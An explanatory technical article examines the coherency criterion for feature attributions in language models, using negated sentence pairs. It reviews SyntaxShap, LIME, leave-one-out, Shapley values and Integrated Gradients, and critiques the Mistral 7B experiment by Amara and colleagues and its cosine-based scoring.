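# The coherency of language model explanations when a small edit reverses the meaning

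## Attributions and the coherency criterion

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a language model, this means roughly one score per word. Coherency is a criterion for judging such explanations by comparing the scores for two nearly identical sentences, usually a statement and its negation. The scores should be similar if the model predicts the same next word after both sentences, and different if the negation changes the prediction. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) introduced both the criterion and the SyntaxShap attribution method, and first applied the criterion to negated sentences and the open model Mistral 7B.

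People use attributions for practical purposes such as debugging. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of someone who finds an invented fact in a summary and wants to know whether the source document or the model's own earlier words led to it. Scores that stayed the same whatever the model did would be useless for this, and so would scores that changed at random. But a single pair of sentences may not be enough to distinguish a random change from a real response to meaning.

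### Next-token prediction and the target

An autoregressive language model writes text one piece at a time. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words but sometimes fragments: in an example from Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, "Himalayas" splits into "Himal" and "ayas". The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A decoding rule picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw from the likeliest few), adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole continuation $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

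$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens that the model has already produced.

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target. In the work on coherency, the target is the probability of the next token that the model ranks first after the full prompt. The attribution is a list of scores, one per prompt token, for how much each token contributed to that probability. A positive score means that the token raised the target, and a negative score means that it lowered it. When two prompts lead to different top tokens, their attributions have different targets.

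Attributions also depend on the scale of the target. The same next token has a raw score inside the model (its logit), a probability, and the logarithm of that probability (its log-probability). Nguyen computed attributions for all three with a single method, on answers that the open model OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 questions, and compared how they ranked the prompt tokens. On Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation, the logit ranking scored 0.62 against the probability ranking and 0.57 against the log-probability ranking. The probability and log-probability rankings agreed least, at 0.47, although a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. Coherency results with different targets are therefore not comparable, even if everything else is the same.

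For longer outputs, researchers must also decide whether tokens the model has generated can receive scores. When Nguyen's tests allowed this, those tokens received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the user's question. The work on coherency avoids this choice by explaining only the first token after a fixed, unfinished sentence.

### Four ways of getting the scores

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the target falls, which takes $n + 1$ runs for a prompt of $n$ tokens. To remove a token, one can replace it with a blank filler token or a random token, or set the attention weight on it to zero so that the model no longer attends to it. Amara and colleagues zeroed the attention; when they also tried random replacements, the attribution methods they were comparing ranked the same. A more serious weakness is that leave-one-out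 tests tokens one at a time. If the target is 0.5 when at least one of two words is present and 0.1 when neither is, removing one word leaves the target at 0.5, so each word scores zero, although together they account for the whole difference.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many words at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many copies of the sentence (15,000 in their experiments), each keeping a random number of randomly chosen words. Later text versions may mask or replace a token instead of dropping it, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). The model processes every copy. Copies closer to the original get more weight, given by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model that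 predicts the target from which words are present, using at most $K$ words, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. Two features matter for coherency. The copies are random, so a second run gives somewhat different scores, though Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little. The linear model also adds up separate effects, whereas the effect of "not" depends on the words around it.

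Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a payoff among players who had earned it jointly. In an attribution the tokens are the players and the target is the payoff. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all tokens in the prompt, $S$ is a coalition (any subset of $F$ that excludes $i$), $|S|$ and $|F|$ are the sizes of these sets, and $f(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The bracketed term is the change in the target when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all token orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of $i$ over all orderings. In the example with two interchangeable words, each word adds 0.4 if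 it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Each therefore scores 0.2, and the two scores sum to the 0.4 being explained.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the effects add up to the model's output, absent features have zero effect, and a feature's effect never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME has the same additive form but sets its weights heuristically, so it breaks the first or third condition. If the perturbed copies of the input are weighted differently, the same regression returns exact Shapley values.

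The exact formula takes a lot of computation. Each token has $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, which is 16,384 for a sentence of 15 tokens, so most implementations sample random orderings, which makes the results partly random again. SyntaxShap reduces the number by allowing only coalitions that fit the sentence's grammatical tree. The formula also doesn't specify how to compute $f(S)$ when the model needs a complete sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two standard methods, which are to fill the gaps from a reference or to average over what would normally accompany the remaining words. The two methods give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence are not.

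Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the target changes as each of those numbers changes. A rate at one point can mislead, so Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline $x_0$ (often all zeros) to the real input $x$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

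The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and $A_i$ is the score of the $i$-th number. A token's score is usually the sum of the scores within its embedding. In theory, all the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, a property called completeness, but in practice the sum can be far off. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, Nguyen found a median gap of 47% of the change in the target, even with 200 steps along the line.

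These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or the meaning of "absent", and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The correct attributions for real models are also unknown, so researchers judge attributions by properties that good ones ought to have, and coherency is one candidate.

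### What coherency requires

Amara and colleagues define coherency for pairs of inputs that differ slightly in syntax but greatly in meaning. The attributions for the two inputs should be similar when the model's predictions are similar, and dissimilar when the edit changes the prediction.

The position paper by Amara and colleagues uses the sentence "After dinner, they are not hungry". Removing the last word from this sentence and from its affirmative version gives two prompts, "After dinner, they are not" and "After dinner, they are". If the model continues both with "hungry", adding "not" has not changed its first choice, and the scores of the shared words, such as "dinner" and "they", should be much the same in both prompts. If the model continues the affirmative prompt with "full" and the negated one with "hungry", adding "not" has changed its first choice and the scores should differ,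 perhaps because "dinner" is enough to suggest "full" but suggests "hungry" only in combination with "not".

The model's prediction determines which demand applies, regardless of what the sentences mean. A model that answers "hungry" both times has guessed poorly about people who have just eaten, but an explanation of its guesses can still be coherent.

The two prompts differ in length, so their score lists do not line up. One remedy in the position paper is to compare the edited tokens separately from the rest. The definition also leaves unclear how different two predictions must be. If only the top token matters, a switch from "full" to "stuffed" counts as a change, but a fall in the probability of "hungry" from 0.9 to 0.3 does not, as long as "hungry" remains the top token. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to set, and they want linguists and end-users to help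 choose edits whose effect on the prediction is unambiguous.

Negation is the usual edit because adding one short word reverses a statement's meaning and leaves the other words unchanged. If one instead replaces "park" with "school" or "basement" in "My sister went to the park and saw a", somebody has to decide how far apart in meaning these places are. The usual measure, distance between embeddings, needs a cut-off that is also a matter of judgement. Language models also handle negation unreliably, so some pairs will get the same prediction and others will not, which allows both demands to be tested.

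Inserting "not" almost always changes more than syntax. It alters the meaning, lengthens the prompt, and changes which words can naturally follow ("yet" is a likely continuation of "they are not" but an odd one of "they are"). Edits that change only syntax are hard to construct. Even turning "The students saw their friends after class" into "The students saw them after class" loses information. The position paper distinguishes two ways an edit can affect an attribution. It can do so indirectly, by changing the prediction, which is the effect coherency concerns, or directly, by changing the form of the input, as when extra tokens or shifted positions disturb the scores whatever the model predicts. Amara and colleagues call separating the two effects a major challenge, and simply comparing a sentence with its negation does not separate them.

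### Coherency, coherence and other neighbours

Coherency is different from Coherence, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. That review examined how more than 300 papers evaluated their explanation methods and sorted the criteria into twelve properties, called the "Co-12" because their names all begin with "Co". Coherence was among the properties that papers measured most often, so a reader who knows this literature is likely to misread "coherent explanation" as one that agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs.

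| Term | What it concerns | Nearest Co-12 property |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the scores reflect what the model actually used | Correctness |
| Plausibility | Whether the scores agree with what a person would expect | Coherence |
| Stability | Whether the scores stay put when an edit changes neither meaning nor prediction | Continuity |
| Coherency | Whether the scores of paired inputs differ when, and only when, the predictions do | Continuity, plus part of Contrastivity |

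An explanation can easily be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This explanation was unexpected, and it was informative because it described the classifier accurately. Nauta and colleagues therefore insist on measuring the two properties separately.

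*SyntaxShap* classes coherency as a qualitative evaluation, among measures of how well explanations meet human expectations, while the position paper by the same authors lists it as a quantitative metric next to accuracy and faithfulness. The second classification seems better, because the model's own prediction determines what the scores should do. Coherency still differs from faithfulness, however. The usual faithfulness test keeps only the top-scoring words of a single sentence and measures how much of the predicted token's probability remains. Coherency compares one attribution with another, without testing either against the model's behaviour in this way. If a model arrived at "hungry" differently in the two prompts, a faithful method would therefore look incoherent.

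Stability is close to the first demand, and Continuity in the Co-12 list is even closer, since it requires that small changes to the input that leave the model's response nearly unchanged not produce large changes in the explanation. The second demand is more loosely related to Contrastivity, which includes the idea that inputs from different populations must have dissimilar explanations. Contrastivity also covers tests that hold the input fixed and vary the target, whereas coherency tests edit the input and let the target change with it. Without the second demand, a method that gave every sentence the same scores would meet the criterion.

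## The first test, on negated sentences with Mistral 7B

In the paper that introduced SyntaxShap, Amara and colleagues tested both demands of coherency on Mistral 7B, using 267 pairs of short sentences. SyntaxShap did better than four standard methods. But its scores depend on the grammar of the prompt as well as on the model, so interpreting its lead requires knowing how the method works.

### How SyntaxShap chooses its coalitions

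The grammatical tree that limits SyntaxShap's coalitions is a dependency tree, which places each word below the word it grammatically depends on. The top word, usually the main verb, is the root and forms level 1. Words that depend directly on the root form level 2, words that depend on those form level 3, and so on. The tree comes from spaCy, a free text-processing library.

On each level, an allowed coalition consists of all the words on higher levels plus any selection from the level itself. The score of word $i$ is then

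$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{A}_i} \bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_i$ holds the empty coalition, every allowed coalition from the levels above $i$, and those on $i$'s own level that leave $i$ out. As before, $f(S)$ is the target when only the words in $S$ are present. $N_i$ is the number of coalitions in $\mathcal{A}_i$. For a word on level $l$ it equals

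$$N_l = 2^{n_l-1} + \sum_{p=1}^{l-1}\left(2^{n_p}-1\right)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of words on level $p$. All coalitions count equally in this average, whereas exact Shapley values weight them by size.

One of the prompts in the experiment is "A mom is not a", which Mistral continues with "super". Suppose the parser makes "is" the root, hangs "mom", "not" and the final "a" from it, and hangs the first "A" from "mom". Level 1 then has one word, level 2 has three and level 3 has one. The formula gives $N_2 = 4 + 1 = 5$, so SyntaxShap adds "not" to five coalitions. With invented probabilities for "super", the calculation might look like this:

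| Words already present | Target without "not" | Target with "not" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| mom, is | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is, a | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| mom, is, a | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The score of "not" is the average change, 0.02. None of the five coalitions contains the first "A", because it is on a lower level. SyntaxShap therefore never compares the complete prompt with the same prompt minus "not", although the two prompts in a negation pair differ only in that word.

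The restriction saves a lot of computation. In this example, the root joins one coalition, each level-2 word joins five, and the first "A" joins nine, for a total of 25 comparisons, compared with 80 for exact Shapley values. A 12-word sentence spread evenly over four levels needs 174 comparisons with the restriction and 24,576 without it.

SyntaxShap-W, the weighted variant, multiplies each word's score by $1/l$, where $l$ is the word's level in the tree. The root keeps its full score, words on level 2 keep half and words on level 3 keep a third. These weights are based on an assumption about language, not on the model's behaviour. Amara and colleagues assume that words near the top should count more because they are the syntactic foundation of the sentence, usually the verb, its subject and its qualifiers.

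### What the tree contributes to the ranking

The dependency tree can change how two words rank even when the model responds to them in the same way. Suppose a prompt consists of a verb and a word that depends on it, and the target is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. Exact Shapley values give each word 0.3. SyntaxShap adds the verb only to the empty coalition, so the verb scores 0.2. It adds the dependent word both to the empty coalition and to the verb, so that word scores the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. SyntaxShap-W halves the dependent word's score to 0.15. The dependent word therefore ranks first under SyntaxShap, and the verb ranks first under SyntaxShap-W.

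The scores also no longer add up to 0.6, but to 0.5 for SyntaxShap and 0.35 for SyntaxShap-W. Both methods therefore violate the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the whole change in the target. Amara and colleagues attribute this to the non-linearity of language models, in which an extra word can lower the target as well as raise it. This explanation seems wrong, because exact Shapley values add up for any function $f$, and in the two-word example extra words only raise the target. The restricted coalitions and their equal weights are enough to break the axiom.

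SyntaxShap still satisfies two of the other Shapley axioms. A word that never changes the target gets a score of zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Symmetry, the rule that interchangeable words get the same score, holds only within a level. Amara and colleagues argue that dropping efficiency does not make the explanations worse, and they cite work by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms can be a poor guide to which features matter. This defence is mostly sufficient for the coherency test, which uses only the order of the scores, not their total. Losing symmetry between levels is more serious because it can change the order.

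Adding a negation also changes the calculation for the other words. Without "not", the example prompt has only two words on level 2, and SyntaxShap adds "mom" to three coalitions instead of five. The score for "mom" can therefore change even if the model treats the word the same way. This is an instance of the direct effect described in the position paper.

The results also depend on the parser, spaCy, which has to work with unfinished sentences. Amara and colleagues warn that it sometimes produces dependencies that linguists would dispute, and for now they recommend SyntaxShap only for English sentences with simple grammar.

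### A weak field of competitors on Mistral

Before testing coherency, Amara and colleagues measured faithfulness on Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They used negated sentences, general statements and sentences from everyday stories, all with at most 15 tokens. They compared SyntaxShap with LIME, FeatureAblation (a form of leave-one-out), SampleShapley (which estimates Shapley values from random orderings), Partition (which groups words into clusters before dividing the credit) and a baseline that assigned random scores.

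One of their measures keeps the top-scoring half of the words and adds up how far the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens fall. Lower values are better. These are the averages over four random seeds for the sentences that they also used to test coherency:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| FeatureAblation | 0.594 | 0.239 |
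| SampleShapley | 0.684 | 0.251 |
| Partition | 0.599 | 0.462 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.273 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.259 |

On Mistral, none of the four standard methods beat random scores. SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W did, and Amara and colleagues present this as a success for building coalitions from syntax. On GPT-2, however, FeatureAblation and SampleShapley cut the loss to about half the random level and did slightly better than both versions of SyntaxShap. It is unclear why the same two methods failed on Mistral. Mistral may perform poorly when a method hides words in its input, or there may have been an error in adapting the methods to it.

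Whatever the reason for this result, it affects the coherency comparison, which Amara and colleagues ran only on Mistral. They preferred Mistral because its predictions are more specific and fit the context better, which is reasonable if the test needs a model that sometimes responds to "not". But this meant comparing SyntaxShap with attributions that, by the paper's own measure, were no more informative about the model than random numbers. Scoring higher than LIME or SampleShapley under these conditions is weak evidence that syntax makes explanations more coherent. GPT-2 would have been a harder test, because two of the rival methods worked well on it.

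### The coherency experiment step by step

The sentences came from the dataset in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether models learn the semantic constraints of function words. Sevastjanova worked on both papers. The experiment used all 534 sentences in the dataset, or 267 pairs. In some pairs, only one sentence contains "not", while in others "with" is swapped for "without".

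Amara and colleagues removed the last token of each sentence and had Mistral predict the next token from the unfinished prompt. It predicted the same token for both prompts in 90 pairs and different tokens in the other 177. Each attribution method then scored the words of every prompt, and the researchers converted the scores to ranks.

To make the two rank lists of a pair equally long, the researchers left out the negation words. They then compared the remaining lists, $r$ and $r'$, by cosine similarity:

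$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{\sum_i r_i r'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i'^2}}$$

Identical lists give a cosine of 1. If a pair of prompts shares four words, and the attribution ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 for one prompt and 1, 2, 4, 3 for the other, the cosine is 29/30, or about 0.97. Even reversing all four ranks gives 0.67, because ranks are always positive. Differences between methods can therefore look small on this scale.

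The coherency score is the difference between the two group averages:

$$C = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{\text{same token}} \cos(r, r') \;-\; \frac{1}{177}\sum_{\text{different tokens}} \cos(r, r')$$

A positive score means that attributions were more alike when the predictions matched, as the criterion requires.

Amara and colleagues write that SyntaxShap's similarities reflect the predictions better than those of LIME, FeatureAblation, SampleShapley and Partition, but they don't say by how much. They present the scores only in a chart, with no values in the text or tables. In the chart's caption they also credit SyntaxShap-W, but in the text they credit only SyntaxShap.

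It also gives no margin of error or significance test for the coherency scores, although the researchers ran their experiments with four seeds and reported the variation for faithfulness. The written comparison doesn't mention the random baseline either. Random scores should have a coherency of zero on average, and their spread around zero would have shown how large a difference can arise by chance.

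### What the sentence pairs can bear

The sentences are short, averaging 5.5 tokens, and repetitive. The dataset contains only 99 different tokens, compared with 3,548 in the set of general statements. Many pairs must therefore be close variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 267 unrelated pairs would. Each pair also shares only four or five words, so one swap between neighbouring words can greatly affect a method's result.

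The two groups contain different sentences, so they may differ in more than whether the predictions match. Replacing "with" by "without" keeps the number of words the same and probably leaves the tree intact, whereas inserting "not" adds a word. If replacements are more common among the pairs with matching predictions, SyntaxShap could get a positive coherency score from the tree alone. If the two kinds of edit are evenly spread, the tree should raise similarity in both groups, and its effect should mostly cancel out. Amara and colleagues do not break the groups down by type of edit, so it is hard to tell which is true. In the group with different predictions, the change of target can also alter the scores by itself.

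The paper's example of a pair with different predictions is "A person has no right" and "A person has died". If these are the prompts, they differ in more than a negation, and the comparison would treat "right" and "died" as the same word. The prompts seem more likely to be "A person has no" and "A person has", with "right" and "died" as Mistral's predictions, because the dataset is supposed to pair each sentence with its own negation. The edit would still change the grammar, since "has" is a main verb expressing possession in "has no right" and an auxiliary in "has died". The scores may differ because the model has completed a different construction, which would also happen with many insertions unrelated to negation.

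The researchers' formulas define the next token as the model's top-ranked token, but in their discussion they describe models that draw at random from the $k$ most likely tokens. If the coherency experiment used such draws, some pairs ended up in their group by chance. Mistral could have the same probabilities after both prompts and still produce "super" after one and "good" after the other. In the position paper, Amara and colleagues point out that a different random seed can change the sampled token and with it the entire explanation. They suggest explaining the distribution over likely tokens instead of a single draw.

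Leaving out the negation word is probably the most consequential choice. It makes the lists comparable but discards the word that reverses the meaning. If one method gives "not" nearly all the credit and another gives it none, but both rank the remaining words in the same order, they get practically the same coherency score even though they describe the model in opposite ways. The position paper has a better idea, which is that the edited word should be decisive for the prediction and should therefore score high. A test of coherency could report that word's score next to the similarity of the others.

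The order of the steps also matters slightly. If the researchers ranked the words before removing "not", the removal leaves a gap in the ranks. For example, if "not" ranked first, the next four words would keep ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their cosine with the same four words ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the affirmative prompt would be 0.994, even though the order is identical. Ranking the words again after the removal would give exactly 1. This difference is small, but it matters because the scale produces only small differences.

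### When the prediction ignores the negation

A companion experiment looked only at the negation word, which the coherency test leaves out. Amara and colleagues labelled 22 predictions that made no sense after the negation, as in "A father is not a father". They reasoned that the model had not taken the negation into account here, so an explanation in line with human expectations should give the negation word a low score. They call this property semantic alignment.

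SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W did the opposite, ranking the negation word as the most important in more than 80% of the 22 cases (at least 18). Amara and colleagues took this as a sign that Mistral reasons differently from people. Because these two methods had also been the most faithful on these sentences, the researchers concluded that faithful explanations need not match human expectations, and that evaluators should decide whether an explanation is meant to describe the model or to make sense to people. They summarize the experiment as showing that faithful methods can give low scores to words that people consider decisive. That may well be true, but in this experiment the methods gave high scores to a word that people would have expected not to matter.

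The general point about faithfulness and plausibility is sound, but this result does not necessarily show a gap between them. A prediction can be absurd even though the negation had a large effect on it. Suppose "father" has a probability of 0.6 after "A father is a" and 0.3 after "A father is not a", and is the top token both times. The negation has halved the target, so it deserves a large negative score. Or suppose the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.3, perhaps because people do write sentences like "a father is not a father until he has held his child". Then "not" deserves a large positive score. In both cases a high rank for "not" would be correct, and nobody who saw the probabilities would find it strange. (In the first case this assumes that the ranking goes by the size of a score and ignores its sign.)

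Comparing the probability of "father" after the two prompts would have shown which sentences belonged in the test. Evidence about how Mistral processes "not" internally would also help. The position of "not" in the tree is another possible explanation, at least for SyntaxShap-W. "Not" usually attaches directly to the verb, so the weighting reduces its score less than the scores of words lower in the tree.

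Mistral predicted the same token for both prompts in 90 pairs, but Amara and colleagues found only 22 negated sentences in which the prediction clashed with the negation. In at least 68 of the 90 pairs, then, the shared token was acceptable after both prompts. For example, "super" can follow "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" equally well, and it may only be the beginning of "superhero". Most of the matching predictions therefore do not show whether the model noticed the negation. The first demand of coherency, as Amara and colleagues define it, still applies to these pairs, but the matching predictions do not establish that Mistral processed the two prompts in the same way.

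### The opposite result in an earlier version

In an earlier version of the paper, Amara and colleagues reported nearly the reverse of the semantic alignment result. For that version they labelled 15 sentences, again with Mistral 7B. SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W ranked the negation word third or lower in 80% of them, whereas LIME and exact Shapley values did so in 60%. Partition ranked it first or second in 60%. At the time, they argued that SyntaxShap was better than the other methods at identifying when a negation had played no role.

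The seven additional sentences alone cannot explain the reversal. In the earlier test, the negation word ranked first or second in at most 3 of the 15 sentences. If the later test had kept all 15 with the same scores, and the negation had ranked first in all seven new sentences, the total would have been at most 10 of 22, but the published figure is at least 18. Either the researchers replaced many of the sentences or the scores changed substantially, and the published paper does not explain why. It would be unwise to rely on either result, because the tests used so few sentences and the conclusion has already reversed once.

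The coherency result was more consistent. The earlier version used 72 pairs, of which 20 had matching predictions, and SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W scored better than LIME, exact Shapley values and Partition. They were still ahead in the published version, which used almost four times as many pairs and a partly different set of methods for comparison. This is somewhat reassuring, though the same team did both tests on the same model and drew on the same dataset. If the scores of the negation words changed between the versions, those of the remaining words may have changed as well.

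Repeating the experiment should be fairly easy. Amara and colleagues have released their code and data, and a single command sets the dataset, model, attribution method and random seed. The instructions list LIME, SHAP, Partition and the two versions of SyntaxShap, which are the methods compared in the earlier version of the paper. Checking the published version would also require FeatureAblation and SampleShapley, which are available in Captum, another public library. A brief search found no independent replication and no later study that uses the coherency score.

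## What the criterion can establish, by logic and arithmetic

Repeating the experiment would show which attribution methods get high coherency scores, but not whether those methods describe the model correctly. Small invented models are more useful for testing correctness, because their correct attributions are known. In such models, correct attributions can look incoherent and worthless ones can look coherent.

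### Correct attributions that break the rule

The idea behind coherency predates the name. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One of these, the Prediction Assumption, holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Applied to explanations, this is nearly the coherency criterion, so the criterion is only as sound as the assumption.

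Suppose a model checks ingredient lists for nuts and answers "yes" whenever it finds "almonds" or "walnuts". For the list "almonds and raisins", all the credit for "yes" belongs to "almonds", since the answer would be "no" without it and the other words make no difference. For "raisins and walnuts", all the credit belongs to "walnuts". Leave-one-out and Shapley values both give the three words scores of (1, 0, 0) for the first list and (0, 0, 1) for the second. Both attributions are exactly right, even though they don't overlap and the model gives the same answer for both lists.

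These lists differ by two words, so they are not a minimal pair, but each is one replacement away from "almonds and walnuts", which has Shapley values (0.5, 0, 0.5). The answer is "yes" for all three lists, while the credit moves from the first word to the last.

Correct attributions can also be alike when the predictions differ. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome" presumably relies on the name of the country in both cases. If the name ranks first both times and the other words keep their order, the rank lists are identical, which counts against the method under this criterion. The same can happen with negation if the shared words have the same role in both prompts and "not" alone changes the prediction.

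How much this matters depends on how often real models reach the same prediction in different ways. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a matching prediction is weak evidence of matching reasoning, because a model reduces a complicated calculation to a few possible answers. With two classes, even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time. The researchers also trained a reading-comprehension model and deleted the questions from its test. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases, mostly with little loss of confidence, so an unchanged answer did not show that it had used the question.

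Next-token prediction is a somewhat better case, because the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens and a match by chance is much less likely. But a prompt like "A mom is a" has only a few common continuations, and a model could produce one of them in several ways.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the Prediction Assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would need a very large number of cases. The ingredient lists suggest that even a disproof is hard to get from a single pair, because an incoherent pair may mean that the attribution method is bad or that the model processed the two prompts differently. The defensible version of the criterion is statistical: if a model usually processes two prompts alike when its predictions match, a faithful method should usually give them similar attributions.

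### Negation as a joint effect of two words

Negation raises a separate problem, because its effect does not belong to any single word. Consider a model that rates the sentiment of a phrase as follows:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\text{good})=1,\quad v(\text{not})=0,\quad v(\text{not good})=-1$$

A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the rating over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" raises the rating by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1, from 0 to −1, if it is added after "not", so its score is 0. "Not" has no effect if it is added first and lowers the rating by 2 if it is added after "good", so its score is −1. Leave-one-out removes each word separately from the full phrase. The rating is 1 lower with "good" than without it and 2 lower with "not" than without it, so "good" scores −1 and "not" scores −2.

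SyntaxShap's scores depend on the parse tree. If the parser puts "not" below "good", the method adds "good" only to the empty coalition and gives it a score of 1. It adds "not" to the empty coalition, which changes the value by 0, and to "good", which changes it by −2, so "not" gets the average, −1.

| Method | "good" on its own | "good" in "not good" | "not" in "not good" | Sum for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
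| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| SyntaxShap | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three methods had complete and exact information about the model. They disagree over what to do with the interaction, the part of the outcome that the words' separate effects leave unexplained:

$$v(\text{not good})-v(\text{good})-v(\text{not})+v(\varnothing)=-1-1-0+0=-2$$

Shapley values split this −2 equally between the words. Leave-one-out assigns all of it to each word, and so counts it twice. SyntaxShap assigns half of it to "not" and the other half to neither word. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, a sensible rule for partners dividing a payoff, but the four ratings don't show that "good" caused half of the reversal.

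No pair of scores for "not" and "good" can predict the effect of every possible removal. The score of "not" would have to be −2, the score of "good" −1, and their sum −1, but −2 and −1 add up to −3. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of different parts of the input among the assumptions behind word-by-word scores, though they are careful not to endorse it. Negation clearly violates this assumption.

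The coherency test leaves out "not", so it can compare only the scores of "good". That score is 1 in the affirmative phrase and 0, −1 or 1 in the negated one, depending on the method. The attributions should differ because the rating has reversed, but with this tree SyntaxShap gives "good" the same score in both phrases. Shapley values assign the entire rating of "not good" to the omitted word, leaving a score of 0 for "good" in the comparison.

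There is still a good argument for comparing pairs. A cruder model might rate any phrase containing "not" as −1 and everything else as 0. Its Shapley values for "not good" are also 0 and −1, so this attribution alone can't distinguish a model that reverses the meaning of "good" from one that treats "not" as a negative word. The affirmative phrase distinguishes them, because "good" alone scores 1 in the first model and 0 in the cruder one. A pair of attributions can therefore contain information that neither has alone, provided that the test compares scores rather than ranks, since a single shared word always has rank 1.

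### What the cosine of two rankings measures

Longer prompts do have ranks to compare, but the cosine gives a misleading impression of how similar they are. Take two rankings of $n$ words without ties. Both lists contain the numbers 1 to $n$, so the denominator of the cosine is always $n(n+1)(2n+1)/6$, the sum of the squared ranks. If the rankings are unrelated, each rank in one list meets, on average, the mean rank $(n+1)/2$ in the other. The expected numerator is then $n(n+1)^2/4$, and the cosine to expect by chance is

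$$c_n=\frac{n(n+1)^2/4}{n(n+1)(2n+1)/6}=\frac{3(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}$$

The lowest possible value comes from two rankings in opposite order. The numerator is then $\sum_i i\,(n+1-i)=n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, which gives a minimum of

$$\frac{n+2}{2n+1}$$

| Shared words | Cosine by chance | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

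So with five shared words, a cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of zero. More generally, Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) proved in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* that any two lists of varying positive numbers have a positive cosine even when their correlation is zero.

Spearman's correlation does not have this problem. As *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the cosine of data from which one has subtracted the mean, and Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks. For two rankings of the same length without ties, the cosine is therefore just a compressed version of Spearman's $\rho$:

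$$\cos(r,r')=c_n+(1-c_n)\,\rho$$

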